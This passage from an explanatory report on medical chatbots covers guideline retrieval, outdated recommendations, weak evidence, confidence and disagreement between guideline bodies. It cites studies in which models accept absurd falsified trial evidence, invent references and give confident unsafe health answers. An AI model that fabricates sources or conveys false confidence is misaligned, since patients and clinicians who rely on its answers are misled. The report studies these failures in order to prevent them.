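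All eight models came out between April 2024 and August 2025, and developers have released more capable ones since. Wang and Chen also tested nothing newer than GPT-5. Current models could do much better, since GPT-5 applied one and a half times as many recommendations as GPT-4o, released only 15 months earlier. But GPT-5 was slightly worse than GPT-4o at recognising recommendations, so a model that improves at one task won't necessarily improve at another. A developer choosing a model now should run all three tests on it.

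### Recall against retrieval

Retrieval makes the model less dependent on memory. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built by the team, that answers questions from 300 guidelines issued by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The guidelines average about 9,600 words each, so finding one recommendation by hand takes time.

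The system splits each guideline at its headings into passages, 10,195 in all. It stores each passage's text with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system looks for passages with a similar meaning and passages that share the question's rarer words, such as drug names. It then gives the model the question and the best matches.

Across 7,901 test queries, the right passage ranked first 81% of the time and in the top ten 99.1% of the time. A system that gave the model only the top match would miss the right passage in about one in five queries.

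Lewis and colleagues measured faithfulness, meaning whether the guideline text supports an answer, on 70 questions. Retrieval raised faithfulness from 34.8% to 99.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Seven experts judged GPT-4.1's answers with retrieval to be 98.7% accurate. On average, each expert still found one unsafe answer from GPT-4.1 and three from o4-mini. An answer can match the guideline text and still be unsafe, perhaps because it leaves out a warning or applies the text to the wrong patient.

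This system's task was also easier than a public chatbot's. It searched the guidelines of one body in one country, so it never had to choose which source to rely on.

Wang and Chen compared several kinds of supplied text on their Cochrane questions:

| Text supplied | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| The abstract of the right review | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Three abstracts found by searching PubMed | 79.9% | 75.2% |
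| A random abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |

The search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, left out the review that contained the answer. The right document helped the model far more than merely related ones did.

The GPT-5 figures for supplied text are estimates, because Wang and Chen retested GPT-5 only on 500 questions it had got wrong. It corrected 79% of those answers when given the right abstract and 23% when given the PubMed abstracts. The 75.2% in the table comes from adding the corrected answers to the original score, on the assumption that GPT-5 would keep all its correct answers. If the search results caused it to get some of those questions wrong, the real benefit is smaller.

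Searching more widely can make a model less accurate. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between editions of a guideline. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current recommendations from 79.7% to 85.3%, while another lowered it to 76.6%. For GPT-4.1, the change was about one percentage point in either direction. In one failure, the tools found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents, and Guan and colleagues think the conflict between them caused the error.

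A small, checked collection of recommendations looks safer than an open web search, at least for the questions it covers. It also makes errors easier to trace, because an editor can see which entry the chatbot used.

### When the supplied evidence is false

A model that relies on supplied text can also rely on text that is wrong. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how far this goes using 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each with the randomised trials needed to answer it. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illicit drug such as mustard gas or heroin.

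The nine models mostly answered as if the trials were real. Without the trials, they expressed uncertainty more often, so they could to some extent recognize that the treatments were implausible. When given the trials, they answered confidently. It made little difference whether the treatment was a nonsense word or a toxic substance.

Telling the model to act as an experienced clinician didn't help. Telling it to be sceptical helped a little, but even then no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher, on average, than for the real treatments. Larger models were no better than smaller ones. When the treatment was a SIM card, one model wrote that this might be some flat, absorbable material. Another wrote that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article, but such open doubt was rare.

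The models had some reason to answer as they did, since the prompt asked what the studies showed and the altered studies did show a result. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the text they receive, and don't claim to know exactly when models should stop doing so. But a person handed a trial of mustard gas would report the result and add that something was badly wrong with it, while the models usually gave only the result.

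Medical training may help, but it is not a dependable safeguard on its own. Zhang (2026) found in *HealthContradict* that language models fine-tuned on biomedical material could use correct context while resisting incorrect context. In Mo and colleagues' experiment, however, the one medically trained model was no more suspicious than the others.

A retrieved page might give the wrong dose, misreport a grade or describe a fraudulent trial. Such errors will rarely be as obvious as a bowling ball, and a model that accepts mustard gas is unlikely to notice them. Developers therefore have to check the text before it reaches the model. They should accept grades only from approved guideline bodies and have a person compare each stored entry with the original. The chatbot can discuss other pages a user brings, but should not take a grade from them.

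### Outdated advice

Old recommendations are a more common kind of wrong text, and models learn many of them in training. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test of this called ConflictMedQA. They took 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each, for example by changing an age limit, a blood sugar threshold or a drug. They then placed both versions in 11 patient scenarios each, for a total of 4,290, and asked seven models whether they agreed with the advice.

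Most models accepted outdated recommendations too readily. GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 92% and rejected 28%. Ministral-8B, a smaller model, rejected 80% of the outdated recommendations, so larger models weren't necessarily better at rejecting them.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how often a model contradicted itself by accepting both versions in a pair, among pairs where it accepted at least one. Even the most consistent model, Ministral-8B, did so in 34% of these pairs. A user of such a chatbot could get either answer depending on how they phrased the question.

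They then tried two remedies. The first was retrieval from a collection of the 195 current recommendations. The second was preference tuning, extra training in which the model sees two answers to the same question, one endorsing the current recommendation and one endorsing the outdated version, and learns to favour the current one.

Retrieval made every model it was tried on more likely to accept current advice, but it didn't always help them reject old advice. In Llama-3-8B, it increased contradictions from 45% to 70%. One likely reason is that the old and new versions were so similar. A model that retrieves a recommendation about the same drug and disease may treat it as support for the old advice, despite the different threshold. Preference tuning alone reduced Llama-3-8B's contradictions only slightly, to 43%, but combining it with retrieval reduced them to 26%. In Ministral-8B, the combination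 reduced them from 34% to 10%.

This result is promising but narrow. Wu and colleagues could tune only three small models, and they trained them on the same 195 recommendations that the scenarios tested, until the models had memorised them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to apply updates it has memorised, but not that it would handle next year's update without more training. A hospital that builds on another company's model may be unable to retrain it.

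The outdated advice in ConflictMedQA was also invented, so a model could not have learned it from an old guideline. Guan and colleagues instead used earlier editions of real guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% of the time and one of two other wrong options only 3% of the time, so most of the wrong treatments it chose had once been recommended. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes built two more question sets from systematic reviews to test for this kind of outdated knowledge.

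Guan and colleagues' results suggest that developers can't avoid the problem just by choosing a model whose training ended after the latest guideline came out. Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. They attribute this to older guidelines appearing in many more documents, so that the training data contains the old advice far more often than the new.

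Models were even worse at recalling what earlier editions had recommended. Their accuracy on those questions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on questions about current editions. Patients ask such questions when, for example, a leaflet from 2018 contradicts what their doctor now tells them.

### How fast guidelines go out of date

Guidelines go out of date at different rates. Wu and colleagues cite research from 2001 on US government guidelines as evidence that guidelines often need reassessing within a few years. More recently, Guan and colleagues traced 3,411 guidelines back through their earlier editions and found that for most of them, less than ten years separated the first edition from the latest. The sample includes only revised guidelines, so it provides little evidence about those that were never revised.

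Fields change quickly when new drugs keep arriving. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity issued guidelines dated 2018, 2022 and 2024 as new medicines became available. But a new edition may change very little. Tan and colleagues note that US flu vaccine advice for the 2024–25 season kept the earlier recommendation that everyone aged six months or older be vaccinated unless they have a medical reason not to be.

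Sometimes a single trial overturns accepted practice, so even a recent guideline can be wrong. Doctors kept the blood sugar of critically ill patients under very tight control until the NICE-SUGAR trial found that this increased deaths. Tayebi Arasteh's claims included 395 practices that had been standard until a randomised trial contradicted them.

The grade for statin use after age 75 hasn't changed, even though the evidence has. A chatbot that checked only for a newer edition of the recommendation would have found nothing to update, so it also needs to check for important new trials.

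### What to store for each recommendation

The following procedure is a proposal based on these findings. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts with a record for each recommendation, which the chatbot looks up before it gives advice. For statins after 75, the record could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Body | US Preventive Services Task Force |
| Country | United States |
| Date | 2022 |
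| Population | Adults aged 76 or older without cardiovascular disease who are considering starting a statin |
| Recommendation | None for or against |
| Strength | None given (original label: grade I) |
| Certainty | Insufficient evidence (Task Force's wording, not a GRADE rating) |
| Replaced by | Nothing so far |
| Newer evidence | STAREE trial (2026), not yet assessed by the Task Force |
| Source | Link to the exact passage |
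| Last checked | Date and name of the editor |

Each population needs its own record. The Task Force's statin guideline would have three, for the B, C and I grades, because a chatbot that retrieved a single summary of the guideline could easily give a 78-year-old the grade for a 60-year-old. The population field should also list who is excluded, such as people with inherited high cholesterol.

Strength and certainty need separate fields, with the original labels and the name of the grading system. If a body gives only one letter grade, the editor should not infer the missing rating from it. Such inferences can easily go wrong, as Tayebi Arasteh's conversion of C to "low" shows.

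Software can fill in much of the record. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the issuing body, date, country, strength, evidence level and patient group of every recommendation in their set. They had no field for what had replaced each one. Reviewers who checked a sample found every title and publication date correct. Strength had the most errors, with 94.5% of entries fully correct. At that rate, about one record in 18 would have a wrong or partly wrong strength, so a person should check this field every time.

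### Who keeps the records up to date

The organisation that runs the chatbot should make a named editor with clinical training responsible for each area of medicine. The model's developer can't do this for every business that uses its model, and guideline bodies don't know which chatbots have copied their advice. An editor's routine could have five steps:

1. Software checks each guideline body's site every week and reports anything new, changed or withdrawn. Some bodies make this easy. NICE, for example, supplies its guidelines through an official data feed, which Lewis and colleagues used.
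2. The editor compares the new text with the old and writes a new record if the advice, the population or the grade has changed.
3. A second person checks the strength, certainty and population against the original document.
4. The editor marks the old record as replaced and links it to the new one. The chatbot stops using it for advice but can still use it to explain why an older leaflet differs.
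5. Before the change goes live, a tester asks the chatbot questions whose answers differ between the two versions. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* uses two dated versions of an infectious disease guideline to test models in a similar way.

The editor should also review every record once a year, and immediately after a major trial or a safety warning. The editor should add a new trial to the "newer evidence" field without changing the grade. If a safety warning shows that the old advice is dangerous, the editor should suspend the record the same day without waiting for a new guideline.

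Creating these records for all of medicine would take a lot of work. Tan and colleagues' collection alone would need more than 32,000. A hospital or small company could start with the questions its users ask most often and add others over time, as long as the chatbot responds sensibly when it finds no record.

### What the chatbot does when a record is missing

A missing record means only that the chatbot has found no recommendation in its collection. It doesn't mean that no guideline exists or that the evidence is insufficient. A model could easily confuse these, since "I found nothing" and "nobody knows" sound alike. The rule should therefore cover each situation separately:

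- No record matches the person. The chatbot asks for any missing fact, such as age or medical history, and searches again. If there is still no match, it says so and doesn't borrow the grade of a similar group.
- The record is overdue for review. The chatbot gives the recommendation with its date and says that newer advice may exist.
- The record has no grade. The chatbot reports the recommendation and says that it has no rating for it. It doesn't estimate one.
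- The search tool fails. The chatbot says that it can't check current guidelines at the moment, and treats any recommendation it remembers as unconfirmed.

In all four cases, the chatbot can still explain what a treatment does, describe its common side effects and help the user prepare questions for a doctor. It should not state a grade or a guideline title from memory, because models did poorly on both. This procedure does not apply in emergencies. A chatbot should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance without looking for a record first.

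For a user who asks about a treatment that isn't in the collection, a suitable reply could begin:

> I couldn't find a current guideline recommendation on this treatment for someone your age, so I can't tell you how strongly experts recommend it. There may be a recommendation I don't have, and a pharmacist or doctor could check whether there's national guidance. I can explain how the treatment works and its main risks.

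The system should log each failed search, without the user's personal details, and send it to the editor. If 50 people in a week ask about the same drug and the chatbot finds no record, that drug should be next on the editor's list.

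## What the chatbot should do when evidence is weak or missing

A chatbot may find the right record and learn only that the evidence is insufficient. That could mean nobody has studied the treatment, the studies were poor, or good studies didn't include people like the user. People also say "there's no evidence" when good studies have shown that a treatment makes no difference. The chatbot should reply differently in each case.

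### Four situations and their replies

Suppose a shop sells a blend of eight herbs for nerve pain, nobody has tested it, and a user asks whether it works. The chatbot can say that there are no studies only if its record shows that a reviewer looked for them, because its own failed search proves little. It could then reply:

> Reviewers looked for studies of this blend and found none, so nobody knows whether it helps or how safe it is. A pharmacist can check whether any of the herbs interact with your medicines. Would you like to go through other treatments for nerve pain that researchers have tested?

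Common treatments can have gaps like this too. The first randomised trial to compare zopiclone-type sleeping pills with a non-drug treatment was not published until 2006, according to *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019). Talking therapy did better than the pills, but the trial had only 46 participants.

When studies exist but are poor, the chatbot can report what they suggest. One example is MALT lymphoma, a cancer linked to infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Doctors used to treat it with radiotherapy or stomach surgery. Low-quality evidence suggests that antibiotics work about as well, and high-quality evidence shows that they do less harm, as Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, explain.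 A patient choosing between these treatments could get this reply:

> Antibiotics may work as well as radiotherapy or surgery for this lymphoma, but the studies are too weak for anyone to be sure. It's much clearer that antibiotics do less harm, which is why guidelines recommend them. You could ask your specialist how they'll check whether the lymphoma has gone and what they would do if it hasn't.

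A chatbot shouldn't hedge in the same way when good studies show no effect. People with subclinical hypothyroidism have a slightly abnormal thyroid blood test but normal hormone levels. Moderate- to high-quality evidence shows that thyroid hormone doesn't improve their tiredness, mood or quality of life. If someone with this condition asks for the hormone because they feel tired, the chatbot could reply:

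> Thyroid hormone probably won't help with your tiredness. Researchers have tested it in people with results like yours, and those who took it felt no better than those who didn't. A guideline panel recommends against it, though that may not apply if you're pregnant or trying to be. Tiredness has many other causes, and your doctor can suggest what else to check.

"No significant difference" doesn't always mean no effect. In a trial of vitamin A for newborns in Ghana, 24.5 per 1,000 babies died with the vitamin and 21.8 without it. The confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.95 to 1.33, so at best the vitamin prevented about one death per 1,000. In a trial of yearly mammograms from the age of 40, the relative risk of dying of breast cancer was 0.83, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.04. Screening might have prevented anywhere from none to about a third of those deaths. Neither result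 was significant, but only the Ghana trial comes close to ruling out a worthwhile benefit.

Good studies may also leave out the kind of patient who is asking. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, describe a 67-year-old woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat and has had a stroke. She must stop the drug before a procedure on her blood vessels. Her doctors have to decide whether to give her a short-acting blood thinner in the meantime, which is called bridging. Guidelines generally advise against bridging for people on drugs like apixaban, but her stroke risk was higher than that of the patients in BRIDGE, a trial of the practice. A suitable reply would be:

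> Guidelines generally advise against bridging for people who take apixaban. But your stroke risk looks higher than that of the people in an important trial, so its result may not apply to you. Don't stop apixaban or add anything on your own. Ask the doctor doing the procedure and the doctor who prescribes your apixaban to agree on a plan, including when to restart it.

Of the six models that Landon and colleagues tested on this case, only xAI's Grok 3 pointed out that the patient differed from those in the trial. It then recommended bridging in three of five attempts. Spotting this difference was useful, but a treatment isn't supported just because the evidence against it doesn't cover a particular patient.

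### Why panels are sometimes firm about weak evidence

The recommendation to use antibiotics for MALT lymphoma is strong, although the evidence of benefit is weak. GRADE discourages this combination but allows it in five situations. According to MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline-writing software, these are cases where a panel would have little regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong.

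| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The patient could die, and the treatment might help | Oseltamivir, a flu drug, for avian flu | For the drug |
| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm is well established | An anaesthetic injection behind the eye for cataract surgery, where drops are an alternative | Against the injection |
| Two treatments seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Antibiotics for MALT lymphoma | For the antibiotics |
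| Two treatments are known to be equally good, and one may be riskier | Apixaban and similar blood thinners in pregnancy | Against these drugs |
| The treatment might cause a catastrophe | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against testosterone |

For avian flu, the chatbot could relay the recommendation firmly and explain that the drug is unproven but the disease kills many of the people who catch it.

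Many panels make strong recommendations on low-quality evidence outside these five situations. Yao and colleagues examined guidelines from the American cardiology societies and the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Of the cardiology societies' 232 strong recommendations on low-quality evidence, 206 (89%) fitted none of the five situations, as did 82 of the oncology society's 122 (67%). Three of the five situations justify advising against a treatment, but about 90% of these cardiology recommendations and 77% of these oncology recommendations favoured doing something.

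The problem extends beyond these two specialties. Qureshi, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations*, looked at guidelines from 23 US medical societies and found 2,303 strong recommendations. About 20% rested on weak or very weak evidence, and another 20% on unrated evidence or none. They didn't check how many fitted one of GRADE's exceptions. A chatbot that finds many strong recommendations on weak evidence may be reading the guidelines correctly, even though GRADE intends such recommendations to be rare.

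Panels that follow GRADE more closely seem better at limiting strong recommendations from low-certainty evidence to the accepted exceptions. In *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, 91 of 104 such recommendations in GRADE guidelines fitted an exception, compared with 19 of 504 in guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine. But even a justified exception can be hard to recognise. In *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) found that roughly seven in ten of the Irish national recommendations they checked fitted one of the five situations, but none of the guidelines said so.

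Panels go further than the evidence for various reasons. Dahm, Holten and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of European Association of Urology Guidelines 2023*, cite research at the World Health Organization in which panel members doubted the value of conditional recommendations or feared that doctors would ignore them. Some were sure that a treatment worked despite having rated the evidence for it as low, and politics also influenced the panels.

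Advice that breaks GRADE's rules can still be good. One recommendation that Yao and colleagues class as inappropriate is for doctors to calculate a patient's risk before a heart valve procedure and discuss it with them. Few people would object to that or want a trial of it. The rules matter more for drugs and operations, which can do harm.

An editor can handle this when creating the record by noting which of the five situations applies or writing "none given". If none applies to a drug or procedure, the chatbot should still report the recommendation as strong, because it has no authority to change the label. It should add that the evidence is weak and that the panel hasn't explained why it was so firm, then ask about the user's preferences.

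### When accepted treatments turn out not to work

Doctors have often had to abandon treatments they had confidently recommended. Many stroke patients, for example, used to wear thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. National guidelines recommended the stockings despite little trial evidence in people who had just had a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients published in 2009, 10% of those with stockings had a clot, compared with 10.5% of those without. Adverse events affected 5% of the patients with stockings and 1% of the others. A chatbot that had firmly recommended stockings in 2008 would have agreed with the guidelines and exposed patients to harm for no benefit.

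Herrera-Perez and colleagues define a medical reversal as a randomised trial finding that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser alternative. They searched three leading journals and found 1,644 trials of established practices, of which 396 (24%) were reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports a lower share in cancer journals, 64 of 495 (13%).

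These figures are high enough to make "doctors have always done this" a poor reason for confidence, but they don't mean that a quarter of medicine is useless. Researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody doubts, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews had confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals, and the list includes the mammography trial, whose result was inconclusive.

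Some reversals happened because doctors had applied good evidence to the wrong patients. Guidelines recommended the antidepressant mirtazapine for depression at any age, but it worked no better than a placebo in a trial in people with Alzheimer's disease. Hormone therapy after the menopause, one of the most commonly prescribed treatments of the 1990s, turned out to be unsuitable for preventing chronic disease.

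When a common practice has no good trial behind it, the chatbot can tell the user, "Doctors often recommend this, but nobody has tested it properly in people with your condition." If a later trial contradicts the practice, the user will at least have known this was possible.

### How likely is likely enough?

Weak evidence doesn't always justify waiting. Doctors use the idea of a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. It depends on three quantities:

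- *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease.
- *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has it.
- *H* is the harm of treating someone who doesn't.

On average, treating gains *p* × *B* and loses (1 − *p*) × *H*. The gain is larger when:

- *p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

If the benefit and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, it is only 1%.

The same reasoning works for other decisions if *p* stands for the probability that acting will help. The table below compares taking an untested supplement with going to an emergency department for chest pain. The numbers are invented, and *p* is 5% in both cases.

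| | Emergency care for chest pain | Untested supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that acting helps (*p*) | 5% | 5% |
| Benefit if it helps (*B*) | 99 | 4 |
| Harm if it doesn't (*H*) | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold | 1% | 20% |
| Average result of acting | gain of 4 | loss of 0.75 |

The chatbot should urge someone with chest pain to get emergency care, even though that care will probably be unnecessary. It should decline to endorse an unproven supplement, even if it can't show that the supplement doesn't work. The two replies are consistent because missing a heart attack does far more harm than missing a chance to try a supplement.

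A chatbot can therefore be right about the odds and still give bad advice. An editorial, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), mentions a chatbot suggesting that a user's heartburn was likely benign without considering the user's history. If heartburn in such a person has a 90% chance of being harmless, the remaining 10% is still ten times the threshold in the table.

If the supplement is cheap and safe, with a harm of 0.1, the threshold drops to about 2%, and a user might reasonably try it. If the user plans to take it instead of an effective cancer drug, the harm could be 20 and the threshold 83%. The chatbot should therefore ask what else the user is taking and whether the supplement would replace a treatment.

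The weakness of this method is that somebody has to choose the numbers. Patients value outcomes differently, and without studies, *p* is a guess. *H* should also include harm to other people, since a chatbot with millions of users could crowd emergency departments with healthy people. Raising *H* from 1 to 5 for chest pain moves the threshold to 4.8%, so a 5% risk would only just justify the trip. Clinicians should settle such trade-offs in advance and write them into the rules as lists of warning signs, because a chatbot that did the calculation during a conversation would have to make up the probabilities.

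### How confidently chatbots answer

In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Experts rated an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarises the study, which appeared in the journal BMJ Open.

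The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots answered confidently throughout, with few caveats, and refused only twice. Meta AI made both refusals, to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

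The audit's finding that half of the answers were bad can't be generalized to all health answers, because the researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and wrote questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the figure. A study by Draelos and colleagues, cited in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, used questions that patients would ask for advice and found lower rates. Between 22% and 43% of answers were problematic, depending on the chatbot, and between 5% and 13% were unsafe.

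The models in the audit are also nearly two years old. Newer studies are narrower but still find problems. In the rosacea study, 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were 10% to 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which leaves users with nothing to check but at least doesn't mislead them. Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, tested ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and other chatbots on a wrist injury and found that their information wasn't transparent or readable enough. Neither study repeated the audit's questions, so they don't show whether the share of problematic answers has fallen.

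### Asking the same question five times

Scientists agree on the answers to most of the audit's questions. Landon and colleagues instead chose four hospital decisions on which doctors differ, and asked each of six models about each decision five times in March and April 2025. They counted each model's most frequent answer as its recommendation.

| Decision | Models in favour | Models against |
|---|---|---|
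| Give blood to a heart failure patient just below the usual cut-off | 4 | 2 |
| Restart a blood thinner before discharge after a bleeding ulcer | 3 | 3 |
| Discharge a patient whose kidney test has worsened slightly | 3 | 3 |
| Bridge the patient on apixaban | 1 | 5 |

Six doctors might have split in the same way. More worryingly, models contradicted themselves, sometimes giving a different recommendation in two of the five attempts. A doctor who asked only once would not have seen this inconsistency. None of the models explicitly said the decision was uncertain. OpenEvidence, the only medical product in the test, never changed its recommendation and sounded the most authoritative, which could hide the uncertainty from a busy doctor.

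Landon and colleagues suggest that doctors ask again or try more than one model. A product could do this by generating several answers and comparing them before it replies. If the answers conflict and the stored record shows no clear recommendation, the chatbot should tell the user that this is a judgement call and give the main reasons on each side. If they conflict but the record contains a strong recommendation based on good evidence, the conflict is due to model error and the chatbot should follow the record.

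Agreement between repeated answers is less informative. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharging the kidney patient all five times but consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. Older models in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* gave the same treatment recommendation ten times in a row, although every model in that study also made things up. Five attempts can also miss inconsistency, because a model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give it all five times about a third of the time.

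### Overconfidence or constant hedging

Studies have documented chatbots' overconfidence better than their hedging. The audited chatbots rarely added caveats. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 21 models tended to settle on one diagnosis too early. All of them failed more than 80% of the time when asked to list the possible diagnoses, but did relatively well at naming the final one.

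Hedging also does harm, though the harm is harder to count. The BMJ Open researchers looked for false balance, where a chatbot gives unscientific claims the same standing as science, but the published summary doesn't report how common it was. A chatbot that answers every question about vaccines with "experts disagree" would mislead parents without stating anything false. A person with chest pain might die if a chatbot says only that "it could be many things."

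None of these studies measured both harms on the same scale, so weighing them is partly a matter of judgement. A chatbot should lean towards doubt about treatments with thin evidence, because trials have overturned many such treatments and some did harm. If a user describes a possible emergency, it should lean towards advising a medical check, because an unnecessary check usually does much less harm than a missed heart attack.

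In both cases, an expression of doubt should specify what is unknown and be followed by something the user can do. The general-purpose models in Landon and colleagues' study often discussed risks and benefits at length, and one wrote "I might hold off" about a blood transfusion. That sounds cautious, but it doesn't tell the doctor whether the trials conflict, whether they left out patients like this one or whether the model lacks a fact about the case. For chest pain, the chatbot can be open about its doubt and still be firm about what to do:

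> I can't tell whether this pain is coming from your heart. Call an ambulance now, because if it is a heart attack, waiting to find out could be dangerous.

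## What the chatbot should do when guideline bodies disagree

A chatbot may find several sound guidelines that apply to the same person but give different advice. A healthy 42-year-old woman who asks about mammograms would get three different answers from the US Preventive Services Task Force, the American Cancer Society and Canada's task force on preventive care. Telling her that experts disagree is accurate, but she needs to know why they disagree in order to choose. She can ignore a body's advice if it is out of date, but if the bodies differ over how much a false alarm matters, her own view should count for more than theirs.

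### Why competent bodies reach different advice

The easiest cause of disagreement to check is the date of each review. A panel that reviewed statins for 78-year-olds before the STAREE trial had far less evidence than one reviewing them now, so the two could disagree even if they used identical methods. Panels working at the same time can also accept different kinds of evidence. One may rely on randomised trials, while another adds observational studies or computer models that project the effects of a policy over a lifetime. Models can be used to estimate effects that no trial has tested, but the estimates depend on the modellers' assumptions.

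Panels also weigh benefits and harms differently. Two panels may agree that a test prevents one death and causes hundreds of false alarms, yet disagree about whether to recommend it. More research won't settle this kind of disagreement unless it changes those estimates a lot.

Guideline bodies can also disagree because their populations and budgets differ. The United States has vaccinated children against chickenpox since the 1990s, while the United Kingdom started only in January 2026. British advisers had worried that adults who no longer met infected children would lose a natural boost to their immunity and get more shingles, a painful disease caused by the same virus. That would have made vaccination a poor use of the health service's money. They changed their minds in 2023, partly because experience in countries that already vaccinated suggested the risk was smaller than they had feared.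 For almost 30 years, a chatbot would have been right to give American and British parents different answers about the vaccine.

The last common cause of disagreement is conflict of interest, where panel members stand to gain from one answer. In 2012 Norris and colleagues compared 12 guidelines on mammograms for women in their forties. Five of the eight panels that recommended routine screening included a radiologist, and none of the other four did. The sample is small, and the comparison doesn't show which panels were right. Radiologists earn money from mammograms, but they also meet patients whose cancers screening caught early, so their views may come from experience as much as from income.

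A disagreement often has more than one of these causes. The chickenpox case involved a budget, a forecast about shingles and, eventually, new evidence.

### Tools for judging a guideline

A developer can't investigate every panel from scratch, but there are standard checklists. The best known is AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation), which an international group of researchers published in 2010. Appraisers score a guideline on 23 items, each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), in six domains:

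| Domain | Items | What appraisers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | A clear question and a defined group of patients |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | The right professions on the panel, and patients' views |
| Rigour of development | 8 | A systematic search, stated methods, outside review and a plan for updates |
| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Specific recommendations that are easy to find |
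| Applicability | 4 | Advice on putting the guideline into practice, including its costs |
| Editorial independence | 2 | No influence from funders, and declared conflicts of interest |

Each domain gets its own percentage:

- domain score = (total awarded − lowest possible total) ÷ (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

Suppose four appraisers use AGREE II to score a guideline on the eight rigour items, each from 1 to 7, and their scores add up to 176. The lowest possible total is 1 × 8 × 4, or 32, and the highest is 7 × 8 × 4, or 224. The guideline therefore scores (176 − 32) ÷ (224 − 32), or 75%. AGREE II sets no pass mark, so a developer has to choose one and justify it.

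The US National Academies published eight standards for trustworthy guidelines in 2011. They are stricter about conflicts of interest than AGREE II, which mainly rates guidelines on whether the panel recorded and addressed them. Under the standards, people with conflicts should make up only a minority of the panel, the chair should have no conflicts, and funders should have no role in writing the guideline. The standards also call for a systematic review, ratings of each recommendation's strength and the evidence behind it, public comment and regular updates.

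Both tools judge how a panel worked and how well it reported that work. A panel can follow sound methods and still be out of date, as the Task Force now is on statins after age 75. A careful panel that describes its methods badly will get a low score. The scores are most useful for screening out guidelines with no visible method and least useful for choosing between two good ones.

Editors can add these scores to the records the chatbot retrieves. At least two people should score each guideline before anyone compares its advice with that of other bodies, so that nobody can adjust a score to favour a preferred answer. Each score should apply to only one edition of a guideline, because an organisation whose guideline scored 80% five years ago may have new members and different methods today.

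### An ordinary disagreement: mammograms from age 40

Breast screening is a good test case because all three bodies are mainstream and publish their reasoning. Their advice below is for women at average risk, a group that excludes anyone who has had breast cancer, carries a high-risk gene variant or had radiotherapy to the chest when young.

| Age | Task Force (2024) | American Cancer Society (2015) | Canadian task force (2024 draft) |
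|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 44 | Every two years | Yearly, if the woman wants it | Not routinely, but every two to three years for informed women who want it |
| 45 to 49 | Every two years | Yearly | The same as at 40 to 44 |
| 50 to 54 | Every two years | Yearly | Every two to three years |
| 55 to 74 | Every two years | Every two years, or yearly if she prefers | Every two to three years |

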